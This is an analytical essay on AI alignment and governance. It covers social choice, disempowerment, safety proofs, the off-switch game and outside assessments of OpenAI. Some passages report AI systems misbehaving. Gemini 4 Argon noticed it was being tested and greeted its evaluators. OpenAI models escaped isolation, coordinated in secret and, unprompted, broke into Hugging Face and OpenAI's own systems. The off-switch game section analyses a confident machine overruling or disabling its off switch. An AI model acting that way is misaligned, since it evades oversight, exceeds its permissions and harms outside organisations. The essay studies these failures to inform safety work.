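- developers have solved the technical problems of safety, so that powerful AI causes no severe, irreversible harm;
- safe development is universal and the law enforces it;
- democracies lead in AI and use it to promote peace;
- AI brings growth that lets every person pursue a good life;
- the benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere.

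These pillars describe a state of the world, and one company can't bring about most of it. The pillar about democracies is more partisan than the Asilomar principle. Anthropic could reply that democratic leadership is the best available way to reach a good outcome for everyone, including people outside democracies. That is an empirical claim about how governments behave, and many of the people such leadership is supposed to benefit would dispute it.

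### Three groups and no winner

Serving everyone would be hard even for a system that knew exactly what everyone wanted. If AI produced a large fund, for example, three equally large groups might disagree about whether to spend it on cash payments, public services or investment for later generations.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
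| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. Whatever the system does with the fund, two-thirds of the people would prefer a particular alternative.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is not just a fault of majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and asked for these properties:

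- The rule gives a consistent ranking, whatever rankings the individuals have.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No individual is a dictator whose preferences always decide the result.

No rule has all of these properties, so somebody has to choose which one to give up, and more data about what people want won't determine that choice. A developer therefore cannot say that its system will simply follow humanity's preferences.

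The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings and must work for every possible combination of them. Each of the usual replies relaxes one of its conditions. Even under the theorem, a system can sometimes serve everyone. If everybody prefers survival to extinction, for example, the system can act on that preference. The theorem also doesn't imply that cycles are common or that all rules are equally bad.

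One reply is to measure how strongly people care. Suppose the groups score the options out of 10.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **14** | **16** | **12** |

Public services win, but if members of group 3 feel everything twice as strongly as the others, their scores should be 8, 0 and 20. The totals then become 18, 16 and 22, and C wins. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring intensity does not escape Arrow's result unless we can also compare intensities between people. A very capable AI might make these comparisons better than we can, perhaps by studying brains, but it would still need a theory of what makes two people's feelings equally strong. Coherent extrapolated volition needs the same theory because it gives weight to strong wishes.

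Bargaining avoids the need to compare one group's scores with another's. A method devised by the mathematician John Nash picks the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without one. If failing to agree is worth 0 to each group, and each group's satisfaction rises in proportion to an option's share of the fund, the method gives about 22 per cent to A, 49 to B and 29 to C. Doubling group 3's scores doubles every product, so the split stays the same. But the result depends on how well each side would do if the talks failed. A country or company that already controlled a superintelligence could do well without an agreement, so a bargain with it would favour it heavily.

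The third reply, and the closest to Gabriel's, is that people can accept a result they dislike if the procedure was fair. But the result can depend on details such as the order of voting. Suppose the groups vote on two options and then put the winner against the remaining one. If they start with A and B, the final winner is C. If they start with B and C, it is A, and if they start with A and C, it is B. Whoever sets the order chooses the outcome, which is a good reason not to let an AI developer set it.

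*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and AI companies. Its members can discuss the options before they vote, and may find a compromise that isn't on the original list. But the assembly would need some way to make the companies follow its decisions, and Arrow's theorem still applies to its votes.

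### Who counts

All these methods require deciding whose interests count. The most literal reading of "humanity" includes everyone alive now and leaves out animals. A machine that served human preferences perfectly might make meat cheaper and so increase the number of animals in factory farms. Under coherent extrapolated volition, animals would matter only as much as wiser humans would care about them. Animals can't vote or bargain, but neither can babies, whose interests are still counted.

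AI systems raise a stranger version of the problem. Suleyman holds that "humans matter more than AI". MacAskill proposes welfare standards for AIs and an income they could spend, though in the interview he argues mostly from human safety. Suppose an AI has an even chance of seizing a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. If it values money in proportion to its amount, it would refuse any deal worth less than $500 trillion. If its developers have trained it to prefer a sure thing, as most people do, it might settle for far less. He compares this with rich democracies, where few people join rebellions because they have a lot to lose.

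If AIs did count morally, we would have to decide how much weight to give copies of the same model. The owner of a data centre could run a million copies with the same preferences, and under majority rule they would outvote a city. Each copy might therefore deserve less weight. MacAskill's "saturation view" in population ethics roughly implies this, because it holds that repeating the same kind of life adds less and less value. But a copy that suffers presumably suffers as much as the original, so giving copies little weight could also excuse cruelty on a large scale.

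Counting future people makes the biggest difference to the numbers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom deliberately leaves them out and asks what would be best for people who already exist. They will all die without a great advance in medicine, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but would live for about 1,400 if a superintelligence stopped ageing and kept their death rate at that of a healthy young adult. Building it now would increase their expected lifespan if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42.

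That calculation compares building AGI now with never building it. It is more useful to compare building it now with waiting a year to make it safer. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, so if the chance of success is 80 per cent, a year's delay lowers the average living person's chance of a very long life by about 0.6 percentage points. Waiting improves that person's chance overall if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than this. In many of Bostrom's models, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

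If a trillion future people also depended on the outcome, and each counted equally, the deaths during a year's delay would be only about 0.006 per cent of the people at stake. A reduction in risk over a hundred times smaller would then justify waiting. Bostrom does not claim that his answer is right all things considered. But a developer who says "humanity" can leave unclear whether that includes future people, and two people with identical estimates of the danger could disagree by decades about when to go ahead depending on whom they count.

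### A destination or a way station

Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence gives people long and good lives, and calculates when to start it. MacAskill worries more about what kind of society would start it. He told Wiblin that philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian because nobody yet knows what the best future is, and that a society powerful enough to make its ideals permanent would make its mistakes permanent too. Fixing obvious problems one at a time isn't enough either, since it could miss a threat to everyone's survival. He proposes "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a good future. His model is the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a way of making decisions and left most decisions to later generations.

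The two positions are partly compatible. Someone could follow Bostrom in moving quickly to AGI and then use his pause to build the institutions MacAskill wants. The positions conflict if building those institutions takes decades, because in the meantime more than a billion people would die who might otherwise have lived for centuries. MacAskill could answer that most of those lives would be worth much less under a permanent tyranny. He thinks a single ruler would probably have the wrong values and no equals to correct them.

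For this reason, MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to one country if there is to be a joint government project. If each of five countries had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five did so would be about 0.03 per cent. But there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one did, and the coalition would then have to function with a dictatorship inside it. The risks are also not independent, because the same technology would tempt all five governments. MacAskill's better argument is that the members' incentives would lead each of them to insist on a rule that the shared AI must not help anyone overthrow a member's democracy.

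A way station is not neutral. Someone who believes her religion already describes the best future will see "keep the options open" as a rival doctrine. But she would have more opportunity to persuade others in MacAskill's society than in a utopia someone else designed.

### Losing influence to obedient machines

Most of these proposals assume that people will stay in charge if machines do what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI disobeys or seizes power.

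"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose influence over governments and companies even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Governments and companies serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because states, economies and cultures have always needed people to make them work. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, each employer has a reason to replace its staff, and those who refuse lose out to competitors. The government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies instead. Those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics.

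Countries with a lot of oil offer a rough comparison. Many of their governments get most of their money from oil, so they need little from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. This suggests that disempowerment isn't inevitable, but is much easier to prevent beforehand. AI could disempower citizens more than oil does, since it could replace the soldiers and officials that even a dictator depends on.

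Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably displace people as the main force in society. He told a Harvard audience that he despises this belief, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He also pointed out that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected today's systems to cause far more unemployment than they have. This is good evidence against rapid displacement, but weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the pressure they describe depends on machines being better than people at almost everything, and current systems are not. Ball accepts that he would have to reconsider if companies run by AI began to outperform those run by people.

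### The dispute of November 2026

The same worry lay behind a public argument between AI companies in late November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people would want to keep making many decisions themselves, even if they made them less well. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any handover of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

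Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Axios stood by its story. Constantin (2026) explains in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei's answer distinguishes between letting AI govern, which he thinks is a terrible idea, and letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his view is mixed. He would accept limits on AI that builds the next AI too independently, and on uses that destroy jobs faster than people can adapt.

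Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta are also building systems to do more and more work alone. But in making this accusation, he doesn't answer the employees' argument or show that Anthropic's products differ in the relevant way.

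The distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear at the extremes but less clear in between. A self-driving car is completing a task, and an AI that wrote the laws would be governing. Deciding one person's claim for disability benefit is a task. If an AI decides all of them, and ministers only sign a yearly summary that another AI wrote, it is making policy in practice, although nobody voted to give it that power. Amodei's principle rules out a formal transfer of power, but Kulveit and colleagues are worried about the combined effect of many useful tasks that each satisfy it.

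Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that democratic control is incompatible with trying to replace people with machines, which nobody voted for and, he believes, nobody would. Nobody voted for the car either, and voters regulated it later, but they did so while they could still withhold their labour and their votes mattered. Kulveit and colleagues expect both forms of influence to weaken. Lovely's belief about how people would vote is also untested, and an assembly like Landemore's would be one way to test it.

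At least some people in the industry seem resigned to the outcome that the executives reject. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company didn't prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. He thought it much better than everyone dying. That may be true, but it leaves out MacAskill's way station and the option of not building superintelligence.

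### Whether superintelligence is worth having

The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein asked his readers in October whether they would press a button that brought new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery if it also meant barely understanding the world and never regaining control of it. *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) reports that Klein's answer was a troubled "maybe not", because people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity. Fondacaro thinks this is the view of an intellectual elite, since most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do. He is right that not understanding the world is nothing new for most people, but Klein's button would also take away the control they still have. A patient who doesn't understand medicine can now sue her doctor, change to another or vote for a different health policy.

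*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophy paper from Stellenbosch University, argues that human-level AI could be worth some risk and that superintelligence is not. An AGI that did most tasks as well as people could take over dangerous work and drudgery, so its benefits are fairly clear. The case for superintelligence relies on much larger promises, such as an end to poverty and climate change, and the paper gives several reasons to doubt them.

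Intelligence has many dimensions. Bats and chimpanzees, for example, are each good at what they need to do. Increasing intelligence without specifying the kind may therefore not help with a particular problem. A machine with the greatest possible intelligence of every kind might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change would come too late. A more limited machine could be faster but might lack the ability the problem requires. Greater intelligence also seems to require more freedom to choose goals, so the features that made the machine useful would also make it harder to control.

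The most persuasive reason is that many of our worst problems are problems of cooperation. A solution to climate change has to work, be morally acceptable and get people to act against their short-term interests. Such a solution may not exist, however intelligent the machine looking for it. We already know how to generate electricity without burning coal, and the difficulty is largely agreeing who pays. The paper concludes that it would be foolish to worsen climate change now by building more and more data centres in the hope that a superintelligence will repair the damage.

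This is a good argument against that particular gamble, but a weaker one against superintelligence in general. The paper's doubts about whether language models could become scientifically creative look weaker after this year's mathematical proofs, and not every serious problem is one of cooperation. Nobody has to give up anything for a cure for Alzheimer's disease to exist, although people might have to for it to be shared fairly. Ageing, on which Bostrom's calculation depends, is also mainly a problem of missing knowledge. Superintelligence is therefore likely to bring large benefits where people lack knowledge, but only small ones where they can't agree.

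Society may also be unable to accept the risks of AGI without accepting those of superintelligence. If running costs keep falling at their recent rate, the owner of one human-level system could afford to run thousands of copies within several years. A society that wanted to stop at the human level would have to limit how many copies people ran and how fast the copies worked, and agree on those limits before the first AGI became cheap to run.

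## Whether a developer can prove that a system is safe and beneficial

Limiting how many AIs run, and how fast, would not settle whether a particular system is safe to run at all. A developer might offer to guarantee this for, say, a hospital pump that uses AI to decide how much of a drug each patient gets. The developer could have several kinds of evidence in mind.

| Evidence | Example for the pump | What its developer could promise |
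|---|---|---|
| Tests | No overdose in 10,000 trial prescriptions | We looked for overdoses and found none |
| Reasoned case | A written argument based on tests, the pump's design and the hospital's alarms | We think the risk is acceptable, and others can check our reasons |
| Probability bound | A calculation that the chance of an overdose is at most one in a million per dose | Overdoses will be at least this rare, if our assumptions hold |
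| Proof | A mathematical proof that the software never orders more than the maximum dose | It will never order more, if our assumptions hold |

Engineers call a reasoned argument that a system is safe a safety case. Even a proof depends on assumptions. For example, a proof that a drug pump's software never orders an overdose assumes that the motor delivers the dose the software orders. It also doesn't show that the drug helps patients, since a pump that never delivered anything would also avoid overdoses. Proving that a system is safe therefore doesn't prove that it is beneficial in any of the wider senses of the word.

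Tests are poor evidence about rare failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure. A developer who wants 95 per cent confidence needs about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if later driving resembles the test, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

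An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had this problem with Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Argon misbehaved much less often than earlier models, but it also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test. At one point it greeted the evaluators reading its reasoning. Apollo was therefore less confident that the improvement was real.

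Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would deceive its developer. If the tests would catch a deceptive model 80 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. But if such a model would recognise most of the tests and be caught only 20 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent.

### The off-switch game

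In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed machines that serve human preferences without being sure what those preferences are, and he describes such machines as "provably beneficial". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a simple game to work out when a machine like this would let a person switch it off.

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no instinct for survival. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the off-switch game, the machine aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain whether its plan is good for her. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the plan or switch the machine off.

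Suppose it estimates that the plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20.

| Choice | Plan is good (0.8) | Plan is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who knows | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Deferring is best because the person will stop the plan if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses what is best for her, the machine never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad for her. The machine does not need a separate rule to obey, because her decision gives it information that it lacks.

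People make mistakes, though. If she chooses wrongly with probability p, she blocks some good plans and allows some bad ones, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × 20 × p = 8 − 12p

Deferring is worth more than acting, which has a value of 4, only if p is below one third. The machine would therefore sometimes be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that it would be irresponsible for a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show her a big red off switch.

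A more serious objection is that the machine has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, the expected value of acting is 9.7 and that of deferring to a perfect judge is 9.9. The gain from deferring has fallen from 4 to 0.2, so the machine would overrule anyone it expected to be wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. This does little harm if its confidence is justified, but people most need an off switch when a machine is confident and wrong.

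The machine's model of people can also be wrong. If the person errs 5 per cent of the time but the machine estimates 40 per cent, it values deferring at 3.2 instead of the correct 7.4, so it acts without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such errors to later work. They also acknowledged that their machine can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. With other sources of information, it might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide.

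A designer could make the machine more uncertain about what a person wants than the evidence warrants, so that it defers to her more often. But this would make the machine less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the person first communicates her preferences. If she is not perfectly rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and even then it may not.

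An idealised machine with the right objective and accurate beliefs is "provably beneficial", but the proof doesn't show that any existing training method produces such a machine. The proof also covers only one person, and Arrow's problem would arise again for a machine that serves several people who disagree.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who also include Russell, want guarantees that don't depend on a machine's motives. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

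- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which states precisely which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

One of their examples is AI that screens orders for DNA. The world model relates DNA sequences to disease, the specification sets a limit on the risk of harmful use, and the verifier must confirm that an order's risk is below the limit before a laboratory makes the DNA.

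The verifier's result can be a proof or a probability bound. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, and think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the tester knows how much of the range of possible cases is still unchecked. Standard sets of tests are at level 2. Each of the three parts faces a serious objection.

**The world is hard to model.** A plan that is safe in the model may not be safe in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. For example, if the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a 1,000-step plan that is provably safe in the model has at least a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of being safe in reality, which is not reassuring. Raising that figure to 99.9 per cent would require cutting the chance of error at each step to one in a million.

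They suggest treating people, who are especially hard to predict, as free to do anything within a specified range. The verifier would then approve a plan only if it was safe whatever people did within that range. This avoids the need to predict what anyone will do, but the wider the range, the fewer plans will pass.

They also argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But the AI's knowledge might be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, whereas the verifier needs a model that people can trust. Causing harm may also take less knowledge than ruling it out, just as a vandal can break a watch without knowing how it works.

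*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should learn models that people can analyse formally, and it cites early work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of the field, points out that even when a model predicts well, errors in a system's observations, memory or actions can lead to unsafe decisions.

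**Harm is hard to define precisely.** Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Advice to take up running is good for most people but dangerous for some with heart disease, so following the rule requires a detailed model of the person asking. A developer could use a simpler measure, such as the number of complaints. But a system that tries hard to reduce complaints might make the complaints page difficult to find. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

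Dalrymple and colleagues recommend cautious rules that forbid more than they need to, such as a maximum dose for every patient. These work well in narrow cases but can rule out useful actions. For example, a rule against cutting people would also forbid surgery. They add that AI could help draft specifications and find cases where two drafts conflict.

They also reply that the difficulty is not special to their approach, because most other approaches to AI safety have to specify the aim somehow. This is true, but a mistake in the specification is more misleading when a proof comes with it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns of this false assurance. Methods that translate ordinary language into formal rules usually produce well-formed rules, but often with the wrong meaning. *Containment Verification* (2026) avoids the problem by guaranteeing only which actions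 an agent can take through a checked boundary, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether the agent lies to people or manipulates them.

Modern AI systems are hard to prove safe because their neural networks contain billions of learned numbers, and mathematicians have no general way to derive a system's behavior from them. An alternative is to check each plan the network proposes instead of verifying the network itself. This is often much easier, just as checking that a chess move is legal is easier than explaining how a grandmaster chose it.

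Developers could also have an AI write out what it has learned as ordinary software, which is easier to verify. The Singapore Consensus illustrates the limits of this approach with the example of a physicist, who can usually program a method she has discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method her brain uses to recognise her mother.

Dalrymple and colleagues' third reply is that AI can write the proofs. A few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so people need to trust the checker but not the AI. This reply looks stronger than it did in 2024, now that Astra has put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form a computer can check. But unlike a theorem about fluids, "this system will not harm anyone" has no exact statement. Better provers therefore solve the third problem but do little to solve the other two.

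### What the programme had achieved by 2026

Dalrymple set up a programme called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One part was meant to develop a general-purpose method for making AI systems safe in this way, but it was cancelled, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the most advanced AI had progressed so quickly that the agency preferred to improve its mathematical tools rather than invest in specialised AI systems that would use them.

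ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now describes an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents could use to produce formally verified work quickly. ARIA plans to demonstrate the tools in cybersecurity first. Dalrymple has become the programme's technical adviser. Verified software would be valuable, especially if AI makes cyberattacks easier. But producing it is a much smaller goal than providing a guarantee about a general AI system, and ARIA's change of direction doesn't show whether the larger goal is achievable.

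The wider field is at a similar stage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists five things that a good method should do:

- never approve an unsafe plan;
- approve every safe one;
- work on large systems;
- capture what the rules really mean;
- leave the agent useful.

No current method does all five. The only kind shown to work in commercial use is monitoring an agent while it runs, which gives guarantees for only one step or a few. In one experiment with agents that carried out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions individually did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

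### What no procedure can decide

Some critics argue that a proof of safety is impossible in principle. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure could take any program and always say correctly whether it would ever do harm.
2. Take any program P, and write a new program Q. Q first runs P in complete isolation, so that P can't affect anything. If P finishes, Q deletes a hospital's records.
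3. Q does harm if P eventually finishes, and does no harm if P runs forever. Applying the procedure to Q would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes.
4. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted.
5. The procedure in step 1 therefore can't exist.

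This is a case of Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. It applies to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs.

The argument is valid, but it only rules out a single procedure that works for every program, and a developer needs a proof for just one program. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops clearly will not delete any records, and we can see this without solving Turing's halting problem.

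In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they point out that developers could build a system from operations already proved to be aligned and require it to stop after a finite number of steps. Developers would have to design the system from the start so that its alignment can be proved, instead of training it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

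A developer could also use a checker that sometimes answers "not proven" and refuse to run anything it doesn't approve. But such a checker would reject some safe programs, because, as the title of one 2026 paper states, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. If a finite set of rules could certify every safe program and no unsafe one, someone could run any program and watch for harm while searching through all the possible certificates. Either harm or a certificate would eventually turn up, showing whether the program was safe, but Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding this. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the lengths of shortest programs, and adds that more computing power would not help.

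A cautious checker must therefore reject some safe systems. The theorems don't show how large a loss this would be. It would be small if the rejected systems were mostly oddities that nobody wanted, but large if they included every system capable enough to be called AGI.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could check every state a program can reach. This is of little practical use because even a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

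Undecidability is therefore a weak argument against ever proving that a system is safe, but a good one against expecting a general method that can certify any system developers train. Current practice is much closer to training a system first and then trying to show that it is safe.

### Present practice and the Hugging Face incident

AI companies currently train a large network, test it and add safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. The company isolates models during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse before releasing them to the public. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000 and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million gets past both. If the same trick defeats both, as many as one in 1,000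 could get through.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) goes further and says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of major training run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but the paper calls those an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. So by its own account, OpenAI can't yet offer the second kind of evidence in the pump table to the standard of those industries, let alone a bound or a proof.

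An incident in July 2026 showed how far developers are from being able to guarantee that a system is safe. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced to see their full ability. The models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The models also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

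Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, compiled the public evidence. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In May, OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating but did not understand the significance. In late June they linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping was "not required". The company's monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until about a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had made it public.

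Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour. Their account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), mainly covers one week in July. It excludes the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, so it can't explain why the company missed the warnings.

The incident doesn't show that a guarantee is impossible, because the models escaped through a flaw in ordinary software, and a proof that the software had no such flaw might have closed that route. This is a good argument for ARIA's decision to start with cybersecurity. But such a proof would have covered the environment, not the models, and it wouldn't have addressed the staff's decision to carry on.

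OpenAI's safety framework was also out of date. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began to revise it in August, after Astra had come close to the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and that its new monitoring needed about 20 per cent more computing power. OpenAI had promised in the framework to update it before any model became critical, but according to Not For Private Gain, it classified Astra as critical before publishing an update. If a company rewrites its framework after reaching the threshold, the framework shows what the company intended more than it limits what the company does.

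### Outside assessors

Until recently, outside experts usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testers were also not fully independent. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication.

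In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The programme the company announced on 16 November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations whose staff will take part.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
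| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour |

Apollo's part is the most like a safety case. Six of its staff will spend four months examining four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI:

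1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. The company could detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim matters most, because failing to find subversion is good evidence only if the assessors would have noticed it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks on site, with access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its staff's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

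Most of these terms are better than METR's were in June. Both Apollo and Transluce can say publicly when a restriction has affected their conclusions. But the ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, since the Hugging Face incident happened during internal tests. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public will have to rely on that committee to act on them.

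NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports other complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September.

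Giving outsiders employee-like access still wouldn't guarantee that a system is safe. OpenAI's employees had the access that Von Arx wants for outsiders, and they missed the warnings in May and June. Outsiders could do better because they have less reason to keep a project on schedule, but they would still be gathering evidence for a reasoned case rather than proving safety.

### Whether to build without a guarantee

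In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no current method could make a superintelligence safe, and that building one with anything like today's techniques would kill everyone. Developers train AI systems without designing what goes on inside them, so they don't know what goals a system has acquired. In the book's view, good behaviour while a system is weak is poor evidence of what it will do once nobody can stop it, and if the first attempt fails, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

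Developers who favour gradual deployment reply that they find problems by using systems, and that it is better to find them while the systems are still weak enough to correct. OpenAI makes a similar case for regulation. It wants governments to agree on safeguards now, even if they are imperfect, and strengthen them with experience. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has also proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. OpenAI hasn't said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

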